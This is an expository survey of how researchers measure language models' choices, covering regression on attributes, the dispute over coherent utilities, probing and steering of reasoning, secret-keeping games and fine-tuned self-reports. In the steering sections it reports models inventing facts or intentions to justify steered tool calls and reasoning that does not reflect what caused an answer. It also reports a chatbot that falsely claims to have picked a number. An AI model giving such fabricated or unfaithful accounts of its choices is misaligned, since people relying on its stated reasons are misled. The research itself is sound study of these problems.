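The fitted weights can also show which attribute mattered most in each choice. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) does this with four attributes, each at a low, medium or high level. It multiplies the difference between the options on each attribute by that attribute's weight, then finds the attribute that most strongly supports the predicted answer. In the worked item, that attribute is rent, with a contribution of −20, although light has the largest weight. An explanation that mentioned only light would therefore be wrong.

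When there are more than two options, researchers use a related formula called multinomial logit. The probability of each option is e raised to its weighted score, divided by the sum of that quantity over all the options. *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025) used this formula to compare the weights that people and language models gave to the attributes of would-be immigrants.

### Testing the fit

A regression will produce weights even for a language model that does not follow a linear rule. If the model rejects every flat above £1,200 and ignores rent below that, the regression will still assign rent a single weight. The researcher therefore holds out some pairs, often a fifth, and uses the fitted regression to predict the choices on them. Both orders and all repetitions of a pair should stay on the same side of the split, because otherwise the regression is tested on pairs it was fitted to.

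A single cue, such as light, can also predict most choices, so the linear rule has to predict them better than light alone does, especially on pairs where the two rules disagree.

Transitivity is another test. If a model prefers flat X to flat Y and flat Y to flat Z, it should prefer X to Z. Any rule that gives each flat its own total produces transitive choices, apart from noise. If a coin decided every choice, about a quarter of all sets of three flats would form a cycle, in which X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X.

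A model can fail this test and still follow a stable rule. Suppose three flats rank X, Y, Z from best to worst on brightness, Y, Z, X on rent, and Z, X, Y on floor area. Tallying would pick X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X on every run, each time by two attributes to one. This cycle rules out choosing by a fixed total for each flat, but the model may still be comparing the flats in a consistent way.

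A model can also pass a transitivity test without considering the options. If X always appears before Y, and Y before Z, a model that always names the first flat produces a perfectly consistent ranking. Swapping the order reverses that ranking, so researchers should test transitivity in each order separately.

### From GPT-3 to later models

Binz and Schulz (2023) were early advocates of this approach in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*. They treated OpenAI's GPT-3 as a participant in psychology experiments because such experiments can reveal how a participant solves a task, as well as whether it succeeds.

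Binz and Schulz began by testing GPT-3 on 12 well-known written problems. It solved six and made common human mistakes on the others. Small changes to the problems then caused it to make errors. In one puzzle, the cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the solver must say which to turn over to test whether every card with a vowel has an even number on its other side. GPT-3 correctly named A and 7. When Binz and Schulz listed the same cards as 4, 7, A and K, it named A and K. They pointed out that the famous versions were probably in GPT-3's training text.

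Binz and Schulz therefore had a program generate new trials for four further experiments. In one, GPT-3 repeatedly chose between two options and had to learn from experience which gave more points. It fell short of the better option by an average of 2.72 points per choice, compared with 3.24 for human participants. But its strategy was less sophisticated. Logistic regression showed that the number of choices remaining did not affect how much it explored, whereas people explore more when they have more chances to use what they learn.

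They also varied the prompts for choices between gambles, combining two instructions, three currencies and two kinds of label to make 12 versions. GPT-3 beat chance in ten of them, so its performance was more robust on the new trials than on the famous puzzles, but it still depended on the wording.

Later models are less sensitive to order. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found a pronounced bias in models with fewer than 32 billion parameters, but much less in GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4. Models that reason before answering, such as DeepSeek-V3.2 in its thinking mode, showed almost none.

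The order of the options can still affect choices that models make without reasoning. In *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), Wasson, Song and colleagues asked five models which of two moral violations was worse. The violations covered seven principles, including fairness and loyalty, at six levels of severity. Presenting the violations in both orders gave 60 sets of choices, one for each combination of model, severity level and order. In 36 of these sets, the model's more probable answers fitted a single ranking of the principles. Random choices would do so in about one set in 400. However, reversing the order changed the ranking, or the way the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. Even GPT-5.2, the most stable model, changed in three of its six comparisons.

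These findings are compatible because a slight preference for one position will rarely overcome a large difference between options, but it can settle a close choice. Wasson and colleagues also switched off the models' reasoning, so their result may not apply when the same models reason before choosing.

### The dispute over coherent preferences

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) argued that large models have coherent value systems. They had 23 models choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, which ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating Earth. They asked each model which state of the world it would prefer and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They presented each pair in both orders and generally asked each question ten times.

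They then estimated a utility for each outcome, meaning a number for how much the model favours it. In their version, the utility of an outcome varies from one choice to the next around an average μ, with a spread σ. The probability of choosing outcome x over outcome y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the standardised difference into a probability. A good fit means that one ranking, with some noise, accounts for the choices. The fit improved with model size, and in the largest models fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed cycles. From the utilities, Mazeika and colleagues also calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

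Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the last result depended on forcing the model to choose. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries on two rating scales. On a four-point scale without a midpoint, the model favoured some countries over others, as Mazeika and colleagues had found. On a five-point scale, it chose "No preference" in every comparison.

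Khan and colleagues concluded that such preferences result largely from how researchers ask about them. This is a strong objection to the claim about lives, but a neutral answer is also ambiguous, because GPT-4o may have been indifferent or training may have taught it to answer sensitive questions diplomatically. A better test would keep the neutral option and offer a choice between ten American lives and one Japanese life. A model that valued lives equally would choose the ten, while one with the alleged exchange rate would be close to indifferent.

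The wider evidence on wording also appears to conflict. Khan and colleagues found that trivial changes to survey questions, such as reversing the order of the response scale, often shifted models' answers by more than the typical difference between human respondents from different countries. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's utilities stayed highly correlated when they translated their questions into seven languages, introduced typing errors and changed the labels. But a correlation across such varied outcomes can remain high even if many close choices reverse. For example, a model could reliably prefer a kayak to an asteroid strike, while its choice between a kayak and a horse changes with the wording.

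### Indifference, averaging and multiple rankings

Both sides also need to interpret cases where a model answers "A" even after the two options are swapped. Mazeika and colleagues treat this as an expression of indifference. GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when the options were $3,000 and a car. When they raised the sum to $10,000, it consistently chose the money, and at $1,000 it consistently chose the car. Counting "A" in both orders as an even split also made the utilities fit better across many models.

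The example shows that the model responds to the amount of money. It does not show that the model uses "A" to express indifference, because a constant bias towards "A" would produce the same pattern. In the regression above, if b is 1, a model at temperature zero answers "A" in both orders whenever the rest of the sum is between −1 and 1. Under either explanation the options are nearly tied, so it is reasonable to average the two orders when estimating a preference.

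Averaging over more conditions can create a ranking that was not there. Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices across all six levels of severity and both orders. This gave clean, nearly identical rankings for four of the five models. For three of those four, the average ranking matched none of the rankings from the individual sets. Researchers should therefore test for a rule before they pool the data.

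Order does not explain all the inconsistency either. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) had seven open-weight models compare jokes, city populations, the half-lives of atoms, and people whom a runaway car might kill. In the car dilemma, GPT-OSS 20B sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. Significant inconsistencies remained in every model and task when the researchers held the wording and order fixed.

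Chawla and colleagues propose that a model's answers come from a mixture of internally consistent rankings. Combining these rankings can produce cycles, as majority voting can even when each voter's preferences are consistent. The mixture often predicted held-out choices better than a single ranking did. In the car dilemma, it needed the equivalent of nearly five rankings for DeepSeek-R1 14B but only one for Gemma 4 31B.

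This evidence against *Utility Engineering* is weaker than it appears, because the statistical test assumes that every item has the same amount of noise. Mazeika and colleagues let the noise differ between outcomes, which can produce some of the same irregularities, but not a true cycle like the one in the car dilemma. Some of the rankings may also reflect patchy knowledge rather than different values, since several models needed more than one ranking for city populations, where only one order is correct.

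Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested coherence by changing the options in steps. If a model prefers flat A to flat B, it should still prefer flat A when flat A's windows get bigger. They took 100 outcomes from *Utility Engineering*, used seven versions of each, from least to most desirable, and compared each version with 30 fixed statements. As an outcome improves, a coherent model should choose it at least as often as before.

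Across 16 model configurations, an average of 59.5 per cent of these seven-step series had no reversal. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning did best, at 80.1 per cent. The models could generally tell which version was better, since they chose it 97.3 per cent of the time when they compared two versions directly. Reasoning raised GPT-5.4's share of series without a reversal from 41.3 to 58.6 per cent, but lowered GLM-4.5's from 79.5 to 70.7 per cent.

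The criterion is strict. A single dip fails a whole series, so a model with a real but noisy preference would often fail. Noise probably doesn't explain every failure, though, because Ajayi and colleagues used temperature zero and found that most repeated choices were nearly unanimous. Knowing the version of an outcome also helped them predict held-out choices. Their predictions averaged 91.8 on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, and 66.4 when they shuffled the versions. Held-out choices can therefore be predicted well even when the detailed ordering fails.

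The evidence supports a weaker claim than *Utility Engineering* makes. Many models rank very different outcomes consistently, but how they rank similar ones often depends on the order, the response scale or the particular comparison. An experiment on flats needs to include close choices, because almost any model would look coherent on easy ones.

### From a consistent rule to a decision

Even a consistent ranking may apply only to the kind of question that produced it. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the forced-choice method with seven models and predicted held-out choices with 94.4 per cent accuracy on average. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations from Chinese as competition entries. If an entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low.

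Offering the models outcomes they preferred did not improve their work. Judges who could not see the prize chose the entry produced for the preferred outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Entries produced under direct instructions to make an effort won 76.8 per cent of comparisons, so the models could improve and the judges could detect it. The models' work got worse when the prize was tied to a harmful cause, so they were not simply ignoring the prize.

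Preferences measured in one setting also do not perfectly predict choices in another. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated models' preferences from direct questions and used them to predict what the models would do in the final round of economic games. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the models obtained for themselves.

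Within the tested format, accurate predictions on well-chosen pairs are good evidence for the second of the four claims about the flats, that the choice follows a stable rule. They don't show how the model reaches its answers. It might compute a total for each flat, compare the flats one attribute at a time, or have learned responses to typical pairs that happen to match the weighted sum. All three could produce the same answers on every trial. To find out whether an internal preference causes the choice, researchers have to read the hidden states with probes and alter them by steering.

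## Finding out when a choice is made and what causes it

Suppose a model compares the two flats in writing before it answers. It mentions the large windows, then flat B's lower rent, then the journey to work, and ends with "A". This comparison may have produced the choice, or the listings alone may have made "A" almost certain before the model started writing. The finished text looks the same in both cases, so to tell them apart, researchers have to interrupt the reasoning, or read the hidden states before the reasoning starts and then alter them.

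### Interrupting the reasoning

An open reasoning model marks the end of its reasoning with a special token. An experimenter can insert that token after any sentence of the reasoning, add "The better flat is", and record the answer. Doing this before the reasoning starts and again after each sentence gives a series of answers, such as B, A, A, A. In this example, the answer changes after the first sentence and stays the same after the next two.

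Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, call this method forced answer completion. They found that Qwen3-4B, a small open model, changed its answer in only 32 per cent of queries, averaged over all their datasets. After the last change it wrote another 760 tokens on average.

The average combines tasks with very different results. When Qwen3-4B had to select one tool from a list, its answer never changed in 97.7 per cent of cases, compared with 58.6 per cent for multiple-choice questions and 19.4 per cent for maths problems with a numerical answer. Many changes were temporary. On the maths problems, the answer changed about seven times on average, but fewer than two of those lasted.

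A forced answer shows what the model would say if it had to stop, but the model may not have settled on that choice. Someone who has only glanced at two listings can name a flat when pressed and still change their mind. The text after the last change of answer may still be useful, because the last change can only be identified afterwards. A probe that Datta and colleagues trained to stop the reasoning early saved about 500 tokens per query and lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy by up to 2 per cent.

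### Reading the choice before the reasoning

To look for an early choice in the hidden states, the experimenter gives the model several hundred pairs of flats and saves the hidden state at the last token before the reasoning. The experimenter then labels each saved state "A" or "B" according to the model's eventual answer. The probe is usually a logistic regression like the one that recovered attribute weights, but its inputs are the thousands of numbers in the hidden state. The experimenter fits it on most of the pairs and tests it on the rest. The usual score, AUROC, is the probability that the probe gives a higher value to a random trial ending in "A" than to a random trial ending in "B". It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

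Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, applied this method to a practical choice, whether to call a tool such as a weather service. They tested two small open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two benchmarks. In the first, When2Call, the model may need to call a tool, answer directly, ask for missing information or reply that it cannot help. They built the second from two parts of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), one where an available tool fits the request and one where none does.

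Before the first reasoning token, the best probes scored above 0.9 for both models on both benchmarks, and above 0.95 in three of the four combinations. About 5 per cent of the way into the reasoning, the score dropped, but it was close to 1 by the end. The early and final readings agreed in more than 80 per cent of cases.

These scores show that the hidden state predicts the choice, but the state may not contain a decision. It also represents the request and the tools, so a probe could detect that a suitable tool is available and predict a call from that. Experimenters should therefore check whether the probe predicts choices better than the features of the options do.

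Another check is to run the same prompt several times. The hidden state before the first reasoning token is the same on every run because the model has not yet sampled anything. If the model chooses flat A on seven runs and flat B on three, that state cannot have fixed the choice, so the sampled text must have made the difference.

### Steering the choice

Steering tests whether the information that a probe finds has any effect on the choice. The experimenter averages the saved hidden states from trials that ended in "A", does the same for "B", and subtracts one average from the other:

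v = mean state for A − mean state for B

Suppose each state had only two numbers, with averages of (3, 1) for "A" and (1, 2) for "B". Subtracting the "B" average from the "A" average gives the steering vector v, which is (2, −1). During a new trial, the experimenter replaces the hidden state h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. A positive α pushes the model towards "A" and a negative one towards "B". The flip rate is the share of trials in which the choice changes.

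Esakkiraja and colleagues computed v from the states just before the reasoning. They added v to inject a tool call where the model had not made one, and subtracted v to suppress a call it had made. Each flip rate in the table comes from 100 examples that they had not used to train the probe or compute v. They used larger strengths for GLM-Z1-9B on BFCL because its hidden states there had much larger values.

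| Model and benchmark | Strengths (α) | Calls suppressed (%) | Calls injected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 4, 8, 12 | 10, 26, 49 | 16, 38, 62 |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 4, 8, 12 | 6, 12, 26 | 11, 32, 53 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 4, 8, 12 | 10, 9, 11 | 3, 13, 21 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 10, 20, 30 | 9, 27, 58 | 29, 52, 79 |

Stronger steering generally flipped more choices, although suppression hardly worked for GLM-Z1-9B on When2Call. A large enough change to the hidden states might disrupt any model, so Esakkiraja and colleagues also tried a vector of similar size from the unrelated task of judging whether statements are true or false. It flipped no choices in either model on either benchmark, so the effect depended on the vector's direction as well as its size.

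The flips don't show that the choice was complete before the reasoning began. Esakkiraja and colleagues took the vector from that moment but kept adding it while the model wrote its reasoning and its answer. Steering may have changed the reasoning, which then changed the choice. Switching off Qwen3-4B's reasoning lowered the flip rates at the highest steering strength to between 18 and 29 per cent, which fits this possibility. A cleaner experiment would steer only at the last token of the prompt.

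### Reasons for a choice the experimenter caused

The reasoning that accompanied the flipped choices often justified them poorly. In one example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark" when the only available tool was for setting the volume. Without steering, the model replied that it could not play the song. With steering, it also noted that the tool did not match the request, but suggested that the user might mean the volume tool and set the volume to 100.

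Two other models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared the steered and unsteered responses and sorted the differences into six categories. They agreed on the category for 161 of the flips where steering added a tool call. In 108 of these, the steered model invented facts, default values or user intentions to support the call. In another 48, it acknowledged an obstacle but dismissed it on weak grounds. They also agreed on 88 of the flips where steering suppressed a tool call. Only four of these involved invented support, and most involved long hesitation or visible wavering.

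Esakkiraja and colleagues describe the models as rationalising the flipped choice. But the steering also affected the reasoning text, so the invented reasons may have come first and helped to produce the call. Either way, someone reading the reasoning would not learn that an added vector had caused the change.

### Choices that depend on the reasoning

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, used a similar design with five small Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models, which lack the special training of reasoning models. The models answered yes-or-no questions in four tasks: spotting anachronisms, judging whether an action was socially acceptable, judging whether a sentence about sport was plausible, and solving short logic puzzles.

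Before the models wrote their reasoning, probes predicted their answers almost perfectly for anachronisms and social judgements, with scores of at least 0.988 for every model. The probes scored between 0.808 and 0.961 on sport, and between 0.688 and 0.878 on logic. Written reasoning also helped most on logic, raising Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 65.4 to 89.6 per cent. Like the maths problems in forced answer completion, the logic puzzles seem to require work that the model does while writing.

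Cox and colleagues also replaced the models' reasoning with an ellipsis, which changed at most 20 per cent of answers for 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. When they instead edited the reasoning to imply the opposite answer, the models changed between 52 and 78 per cent of their answers about anachronisms. Probes had predicted these answers almost perfectly before the reasoning began, so a model can still change an answer that a probe can predict early.

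Written reasoning can have an even larger effect in models that control vehicles. In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) replaced a driving model's reasoning with an incorrect version and kept the camera images the same. The model's score for navigation decisions fell from 72.14 to 11.84 per cent.

For their steering experiment, Cox and colleagues compared the probe's direction with random directions of the same length at right angles to it. The random directions also flipped many answers, levelling off at around half, as we would expect if strong steering damaged a model until it guessed between two options. The probe's direction flipped more answers in every case, and the difference was clearest in the larger models. Without the random directions for comparison, much of the effect of this damage would have looked like evidence that the probe's direction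 controlled the choice.

The steered reasoning failed in two characteristic ways. Some responses included an invented premise, such as that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball. Others gave true premises but drew a conclusion that contradicted them. One response listed limes as the cheapest fruit and then rejected the statement that they were. Cox and colleagues argue that the second kind of failure shows that steering changed the answer without acting through the written reasons. But they acknowledge that they also steered the answer tokens, so the vector may just have favoured "yes" or "no" at the end. Many steered responses were less coherent than these examples. The judge found both false premises and an unsupported conclusion in 108 of 200 sampled responses.

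Steering had almost no effect on GPT-OSS 20B, a reasoning model from OpenAI, even for anachronisms, where the probe scored above 0.9. Cox and colleagues suspect that reasoning models depend more on what they write, but steering changed many of the choices made by Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, which are also reasoning models. The negative result may come from the steering method. Esakkiraja and colleagues left GPT-OSS 20B out of their steering experiment because its architecture, which sends each token through only some parts of the network, requires a different technique.

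### A probe may read the next word

A probe that succeeds partway through the reasoning may be detecting the next word rather than the final choice. Suppose the model is about to write "Flat B is cheaper, but flat A is brighter". Just before "B", the hidden state has to contain the information used to produce that letter, so a probe that outputs "B" there may have detected only the next word. The same can happen just before "A", and an experimenter could then mistake the next word for a decision.

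Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, train two probes of the same type on the same hidden states, one to predict the option that the model will name next and the other to predict its final answer. They test the probes just before the model names an option that it will eventually reject, so that the two targets differ.

They first used artificial puzzles with several candidate answers. In runs that Qwen3.5-4B got right, they analysed the point just before the model first named a wrong candidate, when it had not yet named the right one. The probe for the next candidate was correct in 96.6 per cent of cases, compared with 23.4 per cent by chance. The probe for the final answer was correct in 22.1 per cent, compared with 18.6 per cent by chance, which did not pass their threshold. Results for Llama-3.1-8B were similar, at 86.7 per cent for the next candidate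 and 24.0 per cent for the final answer.

A poor probe could also have produced the low score for the final answer. To check this, Han and colleagues added a representation of the right answer to the hidden states and retrained the probe. When they added it at a tenth of its full strength, the probe's accuracy for Qwen3.5-4B rose to 31.7 per cent. The probe could therefore detect a fairly weak signal of that kind, but the model might encode its answer more faintly or in another way.

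The result did not hold for Qwen3-8B on multiple-choice exam questions. Han and colleagues again looked at positions where the next option named differed from the final answer. The probe for the final answer beat its baseline by 62.8 percentage points, and the probe for the next option beat its baseline by only 23.0. The probe could read the final answer even before the model had named any option. On questions that Qwen3-8B got wrong, the probe usually gave the model's answer instead of the correct one, so it was tracking the model's choice and not just the correct answer.

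Han and colleagues cannot say what reversed the pattern, because they changed the model, the task, the positions and the type of probe together. The task is a plausible explanation. In the artificial puzzles, a probe could not detect the final answer before the reasoning began, so the model may not have had an answer yet. But a model may be able to answer many exam questions without reasoning first.

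None of this refutes the steering evidence. Esakkiraja and colleagues and Cox and colleagues read the hidden states before the reasoning started, when the model was not about to name an option. Steering also tests whether changing a state changes the choice, which no probe can test. Han and colleagues also tried steering, but their experiment failed a preliminary check, in which pushing the model towards another candidate at the point of answering changed none of 400 answers. They draw no causal conclusion from this result and do not use it to dispute the findings of Cox and colleagues.

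In another exploratory test, they took the hidden state from just before one candidate's name and put it just before another's. The model then named the candidate the state came from in 70 per cent of cases, but its final answer changed in only 0.5 per cent, compared with 0.3 per cent without the swap. A signal for the next word can therefore change without affecting the final choice. If the experimenter added such a signal at the answer itself, it could still account for a flip, which is another reason to stop steering before that point.

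In the flats example, an experimenter who probes during the reasoning should train a second probe to predict which flat the model will name next. The probe for the final choice has to succeed at positions where the model is about to name the other flat. Han and colleagues also recommend repeating the analysis with shuffled labels and at random positions, to measure how well a probe can do by exploiting regularities in the text.

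### Asking the model to keep a secret

Researchers often cannot see a commercial model's hidden states, but they can ask it to choose something silently and then test whether its answers fit one fixed choice. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, told 17 models to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 without revealing it. In separate conversations, they asked whether it was 1, whether it was 2, and so on, with 200 trials for each number.

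If a model picks one number before the question and answers honestly, its probabilities of "yes" across the ten questions must add up to 1. For 11 of the models, the total was below 0.05, so they almost always answered "no". A version of GPT-4o from August 2024 had a total of 1.085, close to 1. But its total was 2.18 when the range had three numbers and 0.08 when it had twenty, so the result for ten looks like a coincidence. Most of its "yes" answers were to the number 7.

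In a second game, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini were asked to silently pick an object and answer up to 250 questions about its size, weight and other properties. GPT-4o mini contradicted itself in all 200 games, after about 41 questions on average. GPT-4o avoided contradiction in 13.5 per cent of games. Contradictions became more likely with more questions, which Huang and colleagues take as a sign that the models were trying to fit each answer to the earlier ones without having an object in mind.

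These failures happen because a model's hidden states depend only on the text and its fixed parameters. If the model never writes its number down, nothing about that number carries over to the next turn.

In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) turned this into a formal argument. Suppose the conversation so far fits two secret words, and the next guess requires a different reply for each. A model whose only input is the conversation has the same probabilities for its reply whichever word it supposedly picked, so it cannot be reliably right in both cases. The argument assumes that the secret could have been different after the same opening, so it doesn't apply to a model that always picks "jazz", which could stay consistent by picking it again each turn.

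To test the prediction, Baldelli and colleagues stopped each game of Hangman after four turns and copied the conversation into several branches. In one branch they asked the model to reveal its word. In the others they asked whether the secret was a particular word, either the revealed word or another that fitted the clues. To pass, the model had to confirm the revealed word and reject the rest. Four open models passed in 2 to 12 per cent of games when they saw only the conversation. When the researchers kept the models' hidden reasoning from turn to turn, the pass rate rose to between 82 and 98 per cent. It rose less reliably in a second game, where the models played patients with a secret illness and pass rates with the reasoning kept ranged from 16 to 82 per cent.

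Whether a current chatbot can keep a secret depends partly on whether its developer preserves its earlier reasoning. Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026), in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, note that newer Claude models keep this reasoning by default, unlike older ones. A newer model can therefore store a choice privately, but only if it writes the choice in its reasoning.

On 26 November 2026, Kocakir and Ugurdag played five games with ChatGPT's voice mode. They asked it to pick a five-digit number and to score each guess by how many digits were right and how many of those were in the right place. In every game it said it had picked a number, but its scores became contradictory between the fourth and seventh turns. In one game, its first six scores left 73685 as the only possible number, but when the researchers guessed 73685, it said only two digits were correct. At the end of four games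 it named a number that didn't fit its own scores, and in the fifth it said it had forgotten the number. Five games on one account cannot give a precise failure rate, but they show that "I have picked a number" can be false in a product now in use.

Passing the test would be weaker evidence than failing it. Kocakir and Ugurdag simulated a player that never picks a number and instead gives each guess a score that fits at least one number still possible. It never contradicted itself, and its games lasted 5.92 guesses on average, the same as for a player with a real secret.

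The test also works poorly for options that a model has reasons to prefer. A model that strongly favours light, when asked to pick one of the two flats silently, could confirm flat A in every branch by making the same choice again each time. Failing the test shows only that no fixed choice carried over between turns. The model may still make a decision while it produces a single answer, which researchers can look for with probing and steering.

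## Teaching a model a random decision rule and asking it to report the rule

An experimenter has to know which rule a model follows to judge whether the model explains its choices correctly. A chatbot's existing preferences are unknown and often resemble most people's, so it may explain them correctly by guessing. Researchers can avoid both problems by picking a rule at random, fine-tuning a model on choices that follow the rule without ever stating it, and asking the model to report it.

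### Stating a rule and naming a tendency

In *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024) tested whether GPT-3 could state rules it had learned for labelling short strings of words. Under one rule, a string counted as "True" if it contained the word "lizard". They fine-tuned GPT-3 on ten types of rule until it labelled more than 90 per cent of new strings correctly, including strings altered to catch a model that had learned a slightly different rule. When they asked it to state the rule in its own words, it failed in all 200 cases. After further training on correct explanations of other rules, it still never stated the rule correctly for seven of the ten types.

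GPT-4 did much better without fine-tuning. On the three types of rule it applied best, it stated the rule correctly 72 per cent of the time. But the prompt contained 64 labelled strings, so GPT-4 could have worked out the rule from them, as a human reader could, without using any information about its own process. Sherburn and colleagues accept that stating the rule correctly is necessary but not sufficient to show that a model is describing its own process.

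Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Tell me about yourself*, fine-tuned models to pick consistently either the risky or the safe option in a variety of invented scenarios, without labelling the options as risky or safe. The models could then report whether they were risk-seeking or cautious, with no examples in the prompt. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated the experiment with Gemma 2 9B, a small open model. After training on risky choices, it described its tendency correctly every time when asked questions such as "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?"

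A single word like "risk" is weak evidence of self-knowledge, because the training may simply have made the idea of risk more prominent. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found that adding one fixed vector to the hidden states of Gemma 3 12B produced correct self-descriptions at least as often as fine-tuning did. They suggest that the vector pushes the model towards a concept it already has, and that this affects many tasks. The same push might make the model both pick the gamble and say "risk", much as in Lindsey's "love" example.

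### A hundred characters with random preferences

Plunkett and colleagues made the rule much harder to put into words. They invented 100 characters, each of whom chose between two products of one type. Macbeth, for example, chose between condominiums, and Thor between refrigerators. Each character's products differed on the same five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height for condominiums. For each character, the researchers drew five weights, one per attribute, uniformly at random from −100 to +100. The character chose the product with the higher weighted sum. To learn every character's preferences, a model would have to learn 500 weights.

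A model cannot reliably guess random weights from common sense. Most people like high ceilings, but Macbeth was as likely to receive a negative weight for ceiling height as a positive one, so a guess based on ordinary tastes would get the direction wrong about half the time. The model also could not have read the weights in its original training text, because they did not exist until the experiment.

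Plunkett and colleagues first fine-tuned two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, on 5,000 choices, 50 for each character. They then had each model make another 5,000 choices between new products, again 50 for each character, and used logistic regression to estimate the weights behind those choices. Finally, they showed each model a pair of products and asked how heavily it had weighted each attribute, on a scale from −100 to 100. The model had to give the five numbers without stating which product it would choose. They repeated this with ten prompts per character, discarded any report that left out or invented an attribute, and averaged the rest.

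Each choice and each report had its own context window, so the model could not look back at its choices for Macbeth and notice that they favored low ceilings. A report prompt contained two products but no choice between them, so it did not reveal Macbeth's preferences. The answer format also prevented the model from writing out practice choices and drawing conclusions from them. Anything the model reported about Macbeth's random preferences therefore had to come from the changes that fine-tuning had made to its parameters.

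Because the experiment used characters, one could object that the model was describing Macbeth's preferences and not its own. Plunkett and colleagues used characters partly because training often makes chatbots deny having preferences. They later ran similar experiments in which the model made its own choices, and got similar results.

### Target, learned and reported weights

The design has three sets of weights. Target weights are the random numbers used to generate the training choices. Learned weights are estimated by regression from the model's choices after training, and reported weights are the numbers the model gave when asked. The table shows an invented set for Macbeth choosing between flats.

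| Attribute | Target | Learned | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | +80 | +50 | +60 |
| Rent | −40 | −70 | −60 |
| Floor area | +20 | +40 | +10 |
| Travel time | +60 | +20 | −40 |
| Ceiling height | −90 | −40 | +30 |

The usual measure of how well the training worked is the correlation r between the learned and target weights. It is 1 when the two sets of weights rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they have no linear relation. In the table, r is 0.84, so the model learned most of Macbeth's tastes.

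The researcher tests the self-explanation by comparing the weights the model reports with the weights it learned. Here the correlation is 0.54. The model describes how it uses light, rent and floor area fairly well, but it reports preferring short journeys and high ceilings although its choices favour long journeys and low ceilings.

Scoring the reports against the target weights would be a mistake, because it would penalize a model that learned the wrong weight for rent and accurately reported the weight it learned. The correlation between reported and target weights in the table is only 0.16, partly because the model never fully learned the target rule.

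The invented numbers give the same correlations as the real results for GPT-4o. Across all 100 characters, its learned weights correlated 0.84 with the targets, and its reported weights correlated 0.54 with the learned ones. For GPT-4o mini, the figures were 0.87 and 0.50. The reports therefore contained information about the models' choices, but GPT-4o's reported weights accounted for only about 29 per cent (0.54 squared) of the variation in its learned weights.

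Common sense could still have helped if the fine-tuning had been incomplete. If a model kept some of its original preference for high ceilings, that preference would affect its choices, and a commonsense guess would then match them. Plunkett and colleagues tested this by giving the same report prompts to the models before fine-tuning. These reports correlated with the fine-tuned models' learned weights at 0.10 for GPT-4o and −0.01 for GPT-4o mini, so common sense explains very little of the accuracy. The comparison does not establish privileged access, though, because the original models had never seen the characters' choices, as an outside observer would have.

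GPT-4o dates from 2024, but *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) reproduced the effect in Qwen3. The paper compared five sizes of the model, and accurate reports of the new preferences began to emerge only in the largest.

### Training the reports

In a second experiment, Plunkett and colleagues tried to improve the reports. They fine-tuned the models that had already learned the characters' preferences again, this time on one correct report for each of 50 characters. They then tested the models on the other 50 characters, whose weights had never appeared in a training report. They repeated the procedure with the two halves swapped and averaged the results. The correlation between reported and learned weights rose from 0.54 to 0.74 for GPT-4o and from 0.50 to 0.75 for GPT-4o mini.

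Plunkett and colleagues deliberately used the target weights as the correct answers in this training, even though the learned weights would have described the models more exactly. Where a model had failed to learn a target, its learned weight was probably closer to ordinary human taste. Training on learned weights might therefore have taught the models to shift their reports towards common sense, which would have raised their scores without improving their self-knowledge.

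A third experiment tested whether the improvement extended to preferences that the researchers had not trained into the models. They introduced 100 new characters, such as Jean Valjean choosing between cereals, without training the models on these characters' preferences. They estimated each model's default, or native, weights from 100 choices per character. The models' reports of these weights correlated with the estimates at 0.46 for GPT-4o and 0.40 for GPT-4o mini. After the models were trained on correct reports for the original 100 characters, the correlations rose to 0.71 and 0.70.

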